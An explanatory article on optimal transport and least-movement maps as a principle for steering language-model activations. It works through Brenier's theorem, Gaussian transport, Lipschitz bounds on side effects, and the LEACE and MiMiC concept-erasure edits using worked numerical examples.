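# Least-movement transport maps as a principle for editing model behaviour with few side effects

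## What is a least-movement transport map?

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. Gaspard Monge posed the first such problem in an eighteenth-century memoir on carting earth from excavations to embankments. In the twentieth century Leonid Kantorovich, who was interested in economic planning, relaxed it into a form that computers can solve. Researchers have since used it to compare data sets, recolour photographs and trace how populations of cells develop. More recently, they have used it to edit language models, moving numbers inside the model as little as possible in the hope of changing one behaviour and leaving the rest alone.

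Suppose a language model sometimes writes insults. Its developers want to stop the insults without changing anything else, such as its grammar or its knowledge of chemistry. The usual remedy is further training, which changes the model's weights, the parameters it learned in its original training. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas et al., 2024) points out that this retraining can lower performance on unrelated tasks and is expensive for large models.

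Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Later layers compute from these activations, so changing them at one layer alters the text the model produces. To choose the change, the editor gathers two sets of examples, say a few hundred toxic sentences and a few hundred harmless ones, runs both through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. Rodríguez and colleagues average the activations over the tokens of each sentence, so that each sentence becomes a single point in a high-dimensional space. The points from the toxic sentences are a sample from the source distribution, which describes activations before the edit, and those from the harmless sentences are a sample from the target distribution,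 which the edit should produce.

The simplest edit subtracts the mean of the source activations from the mean of the target activations and adds the resulting vector to every activation. This can cause side effects, which are changes in any behaviour or ability other than the one the editor meant to change. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) warns of edits so broad that they suppress helpful behaviour or amplify spurious behaviour. Rodríguez and colleagues suspect the fixed vector itself, since it can push activations to values they never took during training, where language models are brittle. There are countless other ways to turn the source activations into the target activations, and optimal transport supplies a rule for choosing among them, which the two sets of examples do not provide by themselves.

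### Maps, plans and distances

Write $\mu$ for the source distribution and $\nu$ for the target distribution. A transport map is a function $T$ that moves each point $x$ to a point $T(x)$ so that the moved points have distribution $\nu$. In the formal definition, which Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, sets out, every region $B$ must satisfy

$$\nu(B) = \mu(\{x : T(x) \in B\}).$$

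The share of the target inside $B$ equals the share of source points that $T$ sends into $B$. Mathematicians write this as $T_\sharp\mu = \nu$ and call $\nu$ the push-forward of $\mu$ by $T$.

The definition fixes the cloud's final distribution but not which point goes where. Infinitely many motions produce the same change of distribution, because one can always add a motion that leaves the distribution unchanged (Peyré, 2025, *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*). For example, rotating a round Gaussian cloud about its centre moves almost every point but leaves the distribution the same.

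Monge's problem is to find, among all transport maps, the one with the smallest average cost of movement:

$$\min_{T_\sharp\mu=\nu} \int c(x, T(x))\, d\mu(x).$$

The cost $c$ is usually the distance between $x$ and $T(x)$, or its square. A map that attains the minimum is a least-movement map, also called an optimal transport map.

A least-movement map may not exist, because a map must send everything at a point to the same place. If the whole source sits at one point and the target is split between two, no map can turn one into the other. Peyré gives a subtler example. The source lies evenly along a vertical line segment, and the target lies evenly along two copies of it, one a unit to the left and one a unit to the right. The arrangement with the least movement sends half of what is at each point left and half right, which a map cannot do. Maps can get as close to that minimum as one likes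 by cutting the segment into ever thinner slices and sending alternate slices left and right, but no map reaches it.

Kantorovich's remedy was to let points split. A transport plan is a table that lists how much mass goes from each source point, or cluster of points, to each target one. Its only constraints are that every source cluster sends out all it has and every target cluster receives its full share. Suppose that 60 per cent of the toxic sentences are insults and 40 per cent are threats, and that the harmless sentences divide evenly into criticism and warnings. If insults lie nearest to criticism and threats nearest to warnings, the cheapest plan, in percentages, is this:

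| | to criticism | to warnings | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from insults | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| from threats | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ten per cent of the mass has to move from insults to warnings simply because the shares do not match. The editor can set the first entry anywhere between 10 and 50, and the totals then determine the other three.

A plan always exists, even when a map does not, and for the measures of movement used here there is also a least-movement plan. Finding it between finite sets of points is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem with well-tested solvers. Where a least-movement map $T$ exists, sending all the mass at each $x$ to $T(x)$ is a least-movement plan, so the two problems have the same answer. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) matches clusters of activations using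 entropic regularisation, which adds a penalty for dependence between source and target. The penalty spreads the mass from each source point over more targets and makes the plan quick to compute. In the table, it would move the 50 towards 30, the figure for matching at random, and a larger penalty would move it closer.

The cost of the cheapest plan also measures how far apart two distributions are. With absolute cost, the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that mass has to travel. With squared cost, $W_2$ is the square root of the smallest average squared distance:

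$$W_2(\mu,\nu)^2 = \min_{\pi} \int \|x-y\|^2\, d\pi(x,y),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all transport plans from $\mu$ to $\nu$. Both are distances in the full sense: they are zero only between identical distributions, they are the same in either direction, and a detour through a third distribution never shortens them.

Which edit is smallest can depend on which of the two costs is used. In an example from Peyré, the source is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the target between 1 and 3. One map shifts every point by 1. Another leaves the points between 1 and 2 where they are, since the target already covers that stretch, and moves the points between 0 and 1 forward by 2. The average distance is 1 for both maps, and many other maps tie with them. The average squared distance is 1 for the shift and 2 for the other map, because squaring penalises one long move more than two moves of half the length.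 An editor worried about side effects might well prefer the second map because it leaves half the points in place, but squared cost rules it out.

### What Brenier's theorem rules out

Nearly all the work on steering with transport maps uses squared cost, and the reason is a theorem that carries the name of Yann Brenier, who published it in 1991. *The Influence Function of Transport-based Quantiles* (2026) also credits Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (1989) and Rüschendorf and Rachev (1990). The conditions are mild. Both distributions must have finite variance, and the source must have a density, which means that it has no mass piled up on single points or thin surfaces. Then, under squared cost, there is exactly one least-movement map, apart from differences on a set of probability zero, and it has the form

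$$T(x) = \nabla\varphi(x)$$

for some convex function $\varphi$. The converse holds as well: any gradient of a convex function that turns $\mu$ into $\nu$ is the least-movement map. So one can recognise the cheapest map by its form, without comparing it with all the others.

A convex function is bowl-shaped, and its gradient at a point gives the direction and steepness of the climb there. Along any straight walk across a bowl, the slope in the direction of the walk never decreases. For the map this means that

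$$\langle T(x) - T(y),\, x - y\rangle \ge 0$$

for any two points $x$ and $y$. If $y$ lies to the north of $x$, then $T(y)$ cannot lie to the south of $T(x)$. On a line, the points keep their order.

In more than one dimension, the theorem rules out more than reversals. For example, rotating a flat, round cloud by 30 degrees about its centre passes the test above for every pair of points, because the angle is less than 90 degrees. But the rotation is not the gradient of any function, because a linear map is a gradient only if its matrix is symmetric, and this rotation's matrix is not. The movement is also unnecessary, since rotating a round cloud about its centre doesn't change its distribution. The least-movement map from the cloud to itself leaves every point in place. More generally, under a least-movement map, swapping destinations within any group of points cannot reduce the group's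 total squared movement.

Brenier also proved that, for a source spread evenly over a bounded region and a target that has a density, every transport map with finite average squared displacement can be split into two steps. The first shuffles the points without changing the source distribution, and the second is the least-movement map. Choosing the least-movement map therefore leaves out an unnecessary shuffle. This matters for a language model because each activation belongs to a particular sentence. A shuffle could give a question about soup the activation of a question about tax, even though the overall distribution would stay the same.

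The theorem does not guarantee that the map is smooth. The map can send neighbouring points far apart, for example when the target lies in separate pieces and the source has to be split between them. Known smoothness guarantees require convex regions and densities bounded above and below, and Peyré warns that the distributions in neural networks rarely satisfy such conditions. In practice the exact map may be unstable, and estimates of it from a few hundred sentences in a high-dimensional space are poor. Much of the applied work therefore uses cases where the map has a formula.

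### One dimension

On a line the least-movement map matches quantiles:

$$T(x) = Q_\nu(F_\mu(x)).$$

Here $F_\mu(x)$ is the share of the source at or below $x$, and $Q_\nu$ turns a share back into a position in the target, so a point at the 90th percentile of the source goes to the 90th percentile of the target. For two samples of equal size, sorting both and pairing them in order gives the map. The formula requires only that no single point of the source carries positive mass. The same map minimises total movement whether movement is measured by absolute distance, squared distance or any other convex function of the displacement, though under absolute distance other maps may do equally well. Rodríguez and colleagues treat each coordinate of an activation as a separate one-dimensional problem, partly because the full map is so hard to estimate.

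For two Gaussians the quantile map is a straight line. If the source has mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the target has $m_1$ and $\sigma_1$, then

$$T(x) = m_1 + \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}(x - m_0), \qquad W_2^2 = (m_0-m_1)^2 + (\sigma_0-\sigma_1)^2.$$

Let the source be $N(0, 1)$ and the target $N(2, 0.25)$, so that the mean has to rise from 0 to 2 and the standard deviation has to fall from 1 to 0.5. The formula gives $T(x) = 2 + 0.5x$. But the map $S(x) = 2 - 0.5x$ reaches the same target, because a Gaussian is symmetric about its mean. Under $T$ the points $-1$, $0$ and $1$ go to $1.5$, $2$ and $2.5$. Under $S$ they go to $2.5$, $2$ and $1.5$. Since $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared movements are

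$$\mathbb{E}(2 - 0.5x)^2 = 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 \quad\text{for } T, \qquad \mathbb{E}(2 - 1.5x)^2 = 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 \quad\text{for } S.$$

The 4 appears in both sums because every map that reaches the target has to move the mean by 2, and that common shift adds $2^2$. Maps can differ only in how individual points move relative to the shift, which adds 0.25 under $T$ and 2.25 under $S$. (Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, splits the movement of activations between the layers of a language model in the same way.) The sum for $S$ is larger by 2 because $S$ first flips $x$ to $-x$, which leaves $N(0,1)$ unchanged, and then applies $T$.

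The two maps produce the same distribution of edited points but move individual points differently, so a test of the distribution alone could not distinguish them. If $x$ measured a sentence's formality, $T$ would make the sentences more uniform in tone and keep the most formal one the most formal, while $S$ would reverse the ranking.

Shifting by the difference of means, $x + 2$, has a mean squared movement of 4, less than either, but it misses the target. It produces $N(2, 1)$, which has twice the standard deviation it should. Comparing movement is therefore fair only between edits that reach the same target, because movement can always be reduced by falling short of the target.

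### Gaussians in many dimensions

Take two Gaussians with means $m_0, m_1$ and invertible covariance matrices $\Sigma_0, \Sigma_1$. Let $R$ be the square root of $\Sigma_0$, meaning the symmetric positive definite matrix with $RR = \Sigma_0$, and let $M$ be the square root of $R\Sigma_1R$ in the same sense. The least-movement map is then

$$T(x) = m_1 + A(x - m_0), \qquad A = R^{-1} M R^{-1},$$

and the smallest average squared movement is

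$$W_2^2 = \|m_0 - m_1\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,M,$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The map moves the centre of the cloud and stretches or squeezes the cloud around it. Many matrices $B$ satisfy $B\Sigma_0B^\top = \Sigma_1$ and so give the cloud the right shape, but most of them also rotate it. $A$ is the only one that is symmetric and positive definite, which is Brenier's condition in matrix form. If the coordinates are uncorrelated in both clouds, $A$ multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of its new standard deviation to its old one, as in one dimension.

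When the two covariances are equal, $A$ is the identity and the map reduces to $x + (m_1 - m_0)$, which adds the difference of means. Abdullaev and colleagues and *One Vector or Many?* (2026) both note that the most common form of steering is already a least-movement map under that assumption. Even for non-Gaussian clouds, if one is an exact shifted copy of the other, the shift is always the least-movement map. Real activations do not meet this condition. For example, Rodríguez and colleagues found that activations for toxic and harmless sentences had different standard deviations in Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google.

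On a line, applying one least-movement map after another gives a least-movement map. This can fail in two or more dimensions. Between Gaussian clouds, each least-movement map applies a symmetric matrix, and the product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute. An editor who goes from source to target through an intermediate distribution, using the least-movement map for each step, can therefore introduce an unnecessary rotation.

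### Moving part of the way

Editors often want less than the full change. The transport strength $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far each point travels along the straight line to its destination:

$$T_\lambda(x) = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\, T(x).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ nothing moves, and at $\lambda = 1$ the edit is complete. When $T$ is the least-movement map under squared cost, this construction is called McCann interpolation, after Robert McCann. The distance covered is proportional to $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.3$ the cloud has moved 30 per cent of the way from source to target in Wasserstein distance, though toxicity may not have fallen by 30 per cent. Rodríguez and colleagues used $\lambda$ to control their edits because it has a fixed meaning at both ends, whereas the multiplier on a fixed steering vector has no natural upper limit.

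In the worked example, half strength gives $T_{0.5}(x) = 1 + 0.75x$, which moves every point half of its full distance. The resulting distribution is $N(1, 0.5625)$, whose mean and standard deviation are both halfway between those of the source and the target. In a half-and-half mixture, by contrast, half the points would follow the source distribution and half the target.

The reversed map can merge distinct points at partial strength. At strength $\lambda$ it sends $x$ to $2\lambda + (1 - 1.5\lambda)x$, so at $\lambda = 2/3$ the coefficient of $x$ is zero and every point lands on $4/3$. At full strength the spread is back and the distribution is correct. Peyré shows that a least-movement map under Brenier's conditions keeps distinct points distinct at any strength below 1, again with exceptions of probability zero, so an edit applied partway at least does not merge different inputs.

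### The hypothesis

All of this concerns points and distances. Applying it to language models relies on the conjecture that, among all edits that reach the target distribution, the one that moves activations least preserves most of what the model otherwise does. Several of the steering papers adopt this conjecture with little discussion. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the aim of steering as moving activations to the target while disturbing as little as possible those that serve logic and broader reasoning, and presents optimal transport as the formal version of that aim. Abdullaev and colleagues write that optimal transport defines the "least disruptive" transformation between two sets of activations. But the quantity it minimises is average squared distance in the space of activations, with every direction counted equally. The developers of the insulting model care about many readouts,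 which are quantities computed from an activation, such as the probability of the next word or a score for politeness. Brenier's theorem does not cover how an edit affects those readouts.

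## What does small movement guarantee about everything else?

Getting from distances to behaviour takes an assumption about how steep the readouts are. A readout $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if moving an activation never changes the readout by more than $L$ times the distance moved:

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all } x, y.$$

The smallest $L$ that works is the readout's Lipschitz constant. Some functions have none. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give $e^x$ as an example, because its slope grows without limit, whereas the slope of $\tanh(x)$ never exceeds 1.

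### A ceiling on the average change

Take any transport map $T$ and set $y = T(x)$. The definition then limits the change for each input, and averaging over the source gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(T(x)) - f(x)| \le L\;\mathbb{E}\,\|T(x)-x\|.$$

The left side is the readout's average change per input, and the right side is $L$ times the average movement. Since $L$ does not depend on the map, the map that moves points least on average gives the smallest upper bound, $L\,W_1(\mu,\nu)$. By the same argument for squared cost, the root-mean-square change under the least-movement map is at most $L\,W_2(\mu,\nu)$. Reducing the transport strength lowers the bound in proportion.

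In the first section's example, $T(x) = 2 + 0.5x$ and $S(x) = 2 - 0.5x$ both turned $N(0,1)$ into $N(2, 0.25)$, with root-mean-square movements of 2.06 and 2.5. The root-mean-square change in a readout with $L = 0.1$ is therefore at most 0.21 under $T$ and 0.25 under $S$.

The same bound holds for every readout with slope at most $L$, including readouts of abilities that nobody thought to test. It is the most direct support that transport theory could offer for Rodríguez and colleagues' description of their steering method as "minimally impacting model abilities".

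A classical theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, describes the same ceiling from the other side:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \max_{f \text{ is 1-Lipschitz}} \big(\mathbb{E}_\nu f - \mathbb{E}_\mu f\big).$$

The smallest average movement equals the largest possible gap between a 1-Lipschitz readout's average on the target and its average on the source. Under any transport plan, the gap for a readout $f$ is the average of $f(y) - f(x)$ over matched pairs of source points $x$ and target points $y$, so it cannot exceed the average distance between them. It is harder to prove that some readout's gap equals the smallest average movement. The textbook *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) derives this from a more general duality theorem.

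The theorem shows that there is always a readout with slope at most $L$ whose average changes by exactly $L\,W_1$, so $L\,W_1$ is the lowest upper bound we can give without knowing more about the readout than its slope.

It also provides a test of optimality. *Functional Analysis* (2021) points out that any plan gives an upper bound on $W_1$ and any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower one, so a plan is optimal if its bound equals the bound from some such function. In the earlier example of a source spread over 0 to 2 and a target over 1 to 3, the readout $f(x) = x$ has averages 1 and 2, so no map can move points by less than 1 on average. Both maps in that example achieve 1, so both are optimal. This check is useful because Wasserstein distances are hard to estimate directly. Quemy notes that the error shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions. At that rate, halving the error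 in 16 dimensions takes about 65,000 times as many samples, while checking one fixed readout only requires comparing two means.

### The target fixes the averages

The gap in the duality formula depends only on the two distributions. By definition, every transport map $T$ gives edited activations that follow $\nu$, so $\mathbb{E} f(T(x)) = \mathbb{E}_\nu f$. The population average of a readout therefore changes by the same amount whichever map the editor picks. For example, under both $T$ and $S$, the average of $x$ rises from 0 to 2, the average of $x^2$ rises from 1 to 4.25, and the share of points above 2 rises from 2.3 to 50 per cent.

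Least movement makes no difference to the average readout, which rises by 2 under both maps, but it does protect individual inputs. Under the least-movement map $T$, the readout $x$ changes by $2 - 0.5x$, which is negative for only about 3 inputs in 100,000. Under $S$, it changes by $2 - 1.5x$, which is negative for 9 per cent of inputs.

On inputs from the source distribution, measuring average toxicity or response length cannot catch a bad map, but measuring accuracy on a quiz can, because it compares each answer with the correct answer to that question. For example, if an edit swapped the activations for "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Peru?", the model would answer "Paris" and "Lima" as often as before but get both questions wrong.

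An edit therefore also changes whatever else differs between source and target. Suppose the toxic sentences come from a web forum and the harmless ones from an encyclopedia. The harmless set will then contain fewer questions, fewer jokes and longer words, and every map that reaches it will bring the averages of those readouts to the encyclopedia's level. A difference in the mix of topics has the same effect. An editor who wants to preserve humour needs a target with as much humour as the source. One way to get such a target may be to rewrite each toxic sentence so that only the toxicity changes.

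When an edit misses its target, even averages are not guaranteed. Adding the difference of means guarantees only the averages of linear readouts. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models this way and had another model score the resulting text for 67 behaviours. In 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs they tested, steering one behaviour had a significant side effect on the other. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaboration and terseness, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in these effects, compared with only 9 to 10 per cent for the strongest pattern in unsteered text. Ong and colleagues conclude that steering itself introduces these interactions, so a careless choice of examples is unlikely to explain them all.

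### A longer move can do less harm

Lowering a ceiling need not lower what lies beneath it. Here is a case with two toxic sentences, two harmless ones and activations with three coordinates:

| | toxicity | length | topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| short insult about football | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| long insult about politics | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| short polite remark about politics | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| long polite remark about football | 0 | 2 | 0 |

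Only two maps send the insults to the polite remarks one to one. The least-movement map keeps each sentence's length and switches its topic, moving each point by $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$. The other map keeps the topic and changes the length, moving each point by $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$. Both maps remove the toxicity and produce the same distribution. The readout "topic" has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it can change by at most 1.41 under the first map and 2.24 under the second, but the actual changes are 1 and 0. An editor who wants the model to stay on topic and does not mind changes in length should use the second map, even though it moves the points further.

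Language models respond very unevenly to moves of the same length. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer towards various directions, keeping each activation's length fixed, and measured the change near the output. Small rotations had little effect in any direction. With larger rotations, the most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones, measured by the shift in next-word probabilities. The sensitive directions include differences of means between contrasting prompts, which editors use for steering. The contrast between sensitive and insensitive directions also appears in the text that models write. Random steering directions shifted the behaviour scores that Ong and colleagues measured by only about 0.007.

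The effect of a move depends on its starting point as well as its direction. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space within which small moves barely change the output, separated by boundaries where small moves change it a great deal. A short move across a boundary can therefore change the output more than a long move within a region.

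### Averages leave room for large changes

Suppose the readout is the probability of a correct answer and its average change is at most 0.01. Every input might lose 0.01, or 99 inputs in 100 might lose nothing while the remaining one falls from certainty to zero, which would be a bad result if that input were a question about the dose of a medicine. Squared cost limits such large drops more tightly. If the *root-mean-square* change is at most 0.01, no more than one input in 10,000 can fall from certainty to zero.

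An input's readout can change by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves, so protecting every input requires limiting the longest move. Least-movement maps do not minimise the longest move. In the example with the two overlapping intervals, both maps have the same ceiling on the average change, but the ceiling on the change to any single input is twice as high under the map that leaves half the points in place.

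Equal movement does not produce equal effects either. A fixed steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, yet *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that such vectors strengthened the intended behaviour on average while pushing 29 to 43 per cent of samples in the opposite direction. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found data sets in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs, and traced part of the variation to incidental features such as how a question presented its answer options. Even the intended effect varied in direction from one input to the next, and there is little reason to expect side effects to be more uniform.

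### How steep is a transformer?

How useful the ceiling is depends on $L$. Almost all language models are transformers, in which layers of self-attention alternate with small networks that process each token separately. For each token, self-attention scores the tokens in its context by taking dot products of activations. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is a weighted average.

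Kim and colleagues proved that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Their simplest case, in which each token is a single number and one token is zero, shows why. The zero token's scores are all equal, so its output is the mean of the tokens. As it moves away from zero, its attention weights shift towards the tokens on one side, and they shift faster the more spread out the other tokens are. The slope of its output at zero is a learned constant times the variance of the tokens, plus one over the number of tokens. If the learned constant is 1, the slope is 67 for the tokens 0, −10 and 10, and 6,667 for the tokens 0, −100 and 100.

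The steepness of attention comes from its dot products, which multiply activations by one another, and not from softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax alone has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. Perturbing the attention scores of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced ratios of output change to input change of up to 0.4999.

Real transformers rescale each token before attention, which keeps the inputs within a bounded region where the constant is finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that the constant grows at most like $\sqrt{n}$ with the number of tokens $n$, and that some inputs come close to this worst case at realistic lengths. On passages of ordinary text of up to 100 tokens, the sensitivity of attention layers in BERT, an older language model from Google, grew more slowly, at roughly $n^{1/4}$. In the trained GPT-2, growth sometimes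 exceeded $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because its tokens also became larger in longer passages. The rescaling step is itself very sensitive to small changes in vectors near zero, because it divides each vector by its own size.

So a single attention layer is manageable, but depth is a bigger problem because the constants of successive layers multiply. Transformers add each block's output to its input, so even a block with a constant of 1 can double a difference, and 60 such blocks give a bound of $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the steepness by removing the rescaling, modifying the attention and the additions, and limiting the weights after every training step. With a provable bound of 10, their 145-million-parameter transformer predicted the next token correctly 21 per cent of the time,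 against 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to relax the limits until the bound reached $10^{264}$.

A bound of that size is useless for judging an edit. It guarantees a change of less than 0.01 only for movements below $10^{-266}$, while the smallest positive number in ordinary single-precision arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$. For movements of practical size the bound is above 1, and a probability can never change by more than 1 anyway.

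The model's true sensitivity is probably far lower than the worst-case bound. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, Newhouse and colleagues found no activation entry above 160 in their network, while the ordinary model reached 148,480. They took this as a sign that their network operates far from the worst case. But computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable in general, and papers that need a small constant tend to assume one. *BlockCert* (2025), for example, assumes that TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, is Lipschitz, and uses constants that hold only locally.

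### When the ceiling is informative

Local constants are more promising because the change in the readout from $x$ to $T(x)$ depends only on how steep the readout is along the line between them, not on the worst case elsewhere in activation space. An editor can sample slopes along those lines for real inputs, but this gives an estimate rather than a proof, since the readout may be steeper between samples. Once slopes differ between inputs and directions, the map that minimises ordinary distance no longer gives the lowest bound on this change, which is the argument for reweighted distances.

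Editing late in the network helps because fewer layers' Lipschitz constants have to be multiplied together. In the extreme case, a linear readout $w \cdot x$ taken directly from the edited activation, the constant is exactly $\|w\|$. But an editor who knows $w$ can compute the change for every input and doesn't need a bound. The bound is most useful for readouts that nobody has written down, but their Lipschitz constants are also the hardest to establish.

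For a readout that can be measured, the averages supply a floor as well. The average change per input can never be smaller than the change in the average, so for every map that reaches the target,

$$|\mathbb{E}_\nu f - \mathbb{E}_\mu f| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|f(T(x)) - f(x)| \;\le\; L\;\mathbb{E}\,\|T(x)-x\|.$$

The editor can estimate the floor from the two sets of examples before editing anything. If the floor is already too high, the editor needs a different target. If it is low, the ceiling is informative when $L$ times the average movement is well below the readout's natural range. With an average movement of 2, a slope of 0.05 limits the average change in a probability to 0.1, but a slope of 0.5 limits it only to 1, and no probability can change by more than that anyway. Even an informative ceiling applies only to the average change over inputs that resemble the source examples. For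 the deep readouts of a language model, the provable value of $L$ is far too large, so experiments are needed to find out whether least movement limits their side effects.

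## What is the smallest edit that removes or switches a concept?

A transport map has to reproduce the whole target distribution, which may be more than an editor needs. To hide gender from a classifier that screens job applications, it may be enough to make the activations for men and women look alike to that classifier. A weaker requirement leaves more edits to choose from, and the cheapest of them moves points less. Several well-known edits are solutions to one problem of this kind. Each minimises the mean squared movement

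$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s(X)-X\|^2$$

over possible edits $s$, where $X$ is a random activation. They differ in what the edited activations have to satisfy and in which inputs the edit may move.

### Hiding a concept from linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes a score $a\cdot x + c$ from an activation $x$ and bases its prediction on that score. Activations *linearly guard* a concept if no such classifier has a lower average loss than one that gives every input the same score. This must hold for every convex loss, including the losses used to train logistic and least-squares classifiers.

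*LEACE* (2023) proves that activations guard a concept in this sense exactly when the classes have the same mean activation. Suppose toxic and harmless sentences both have mean activation $m$, and a linear classifier gives each activation $x$ the score $a\cdot x + c$. The average score is then $a\cdot m + c$ for both classes. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss averaged over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score, so a classifier that gives every input the score $a\cdot m + c$ does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear score is correlated with the concept, and a least-squares classifier can use it to do better than a constant score.

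Setting every activation to zero would satisfy the requirement, as Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, point out, but it would destroy everything else too. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that moves activations least among affine edits, which multiply by a matrix and add a fixed vector. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of all activations, with both classes pooled, and let $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$. Then

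$$r(x) = x - W^{-1} P\, W (x-\mu).$$

Multiplying by $W$ whitens the activations, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The matrix $P$ projects onto the direction in which the whitened class means differ, and subtracting that component removes the difference. Multiplying by $W^{-1}$ undoes the whitening. For two classes whose means differ by $\delta$, the formula simplifies to

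$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

Every point moves along $\delta$, by an amount that depends on how strongly the best least-squares detector of the concept responds to it.

The whitening reduces movement when coordinates are correlated. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and the class means differ only in the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero produces a mean squared movement of 1. LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second coordinate, which is 0.8 times that coordinate, and this reduces the mean squared movement to 0.36. Linear classifiers can't use the prediction to distinguish the classes, because the classes have the same mean in the second coordinate.

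LEACE also makes the smallest mean-square change of any affine eraser in every norm that comes from an inner product, whether the norm weights all directions equally or some more than others. This holds even when all the weight is on a single direction, so no other affine eraser changes any linear readout less in mean square. For linear readouts, this result is much stronger than the upper bounds in the previous section, because it requires no Lipschitz constant and holds for all linear readouts at once.

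An editor who knows each input's class can erase the concept with less movement. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* proves that the smallest such edit shifts each class by a fixed vector, so that both class means land on the overall mean. If the classes are the same size, each moves by half the difference between their means. But an edit that depends on the class can leave a new trace of it. If activations were whole numbers and the class means differed by 0.6, one class would end up 0.3 above whole numbers and the other 0.3 below, and a nonlinear classifier could separate them perfectly. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on such edited data often detected the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the concept, because it computes the new activation from the old one alone.

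### Erasing toxicity and steering away from it

Erasure may be what the editor wants for gender, but it suits toxicity poorly, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text won't necessarily write the harmless kind. Singh and colleagues warn that it might even write toxic text more often. Erasure moves both class means to a shared point between them, whereas steering should leave harmless activations unchanged and move the toxic ones to match them.

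Singh and colleagues therefore move only the source class and require its mean to land on the target mean. The smallest affine edit that does this adds the difference of means, $\delta$, to every source activation. No other form of edit can be smaller, because moving the mean by $\delta$ requires an average squared movement of at least $\|\delta\|^2$, as in the first section's example, and a fixed shift achieves that minimum. The same argument works for any weighting of directions. People had been steering models with such vectors for some time without a derivation of this kind.

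### Matching the spread as well

Let the source have mean $(0,0)$ and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, and the target mean $(2,0)$ and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. Adding the difference of means moves every source point by 2, a squared distance of $2^2 = 4$. The source's first coordinate then has the same mean as the target's, but its standard deviation is still 1 and the target's is 2. No linear classifier can use this difference, but a nonlinear one can. If both distributions are Gaussian and equally common, a classifier that labels points as source when their first coordinate lies within 1.36 of the mean is right 66 per cent of the time.

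Singh and colleagues' second edit must also match the covariances. They call the solution MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". It uses the first section's formula for the least-movement map between two Gaussians, which they credit to Knott and Smith (1984). MiMiC is the smallest edit that matches means and covariances, even if the activations are not Gaussian. In the example it is $T(x) = (2 + 2x_1,\; x_2)$. The displacement is $(2 + x_1,\, 0)$, so the mean squared displacement is $4 + 1 = 5$.

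If both distributions are Gaussian, MiMiC reproduces the target completely, and its mean squared movement of 5 equals the squared Wasserstein distance. For other targets with the same mean and covariance, the full least-movement map can require more movement. Suppose the target's first coordinate is 0 or 4 with equal probability, independently of the second, which still gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The least-movement map from the Gaussian source changes negative first coordinates to 0 and the rest to 4, with a mean squared movement of 5.81. MiMiC's is still 5, but it leaves 38 per cent of points with a first coordinate between 1 and 3, where the target has none.

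| What has to match | Cheapest edit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| means | difference of means | 4 |
| means and covariances | MiMiC | 5 |
| full distribution, Gaussian target | MiMiC | 5 |
| full distribution, first coordinate 0 or 4 | send negative values to 0, the rest to 4 | 5.81 |

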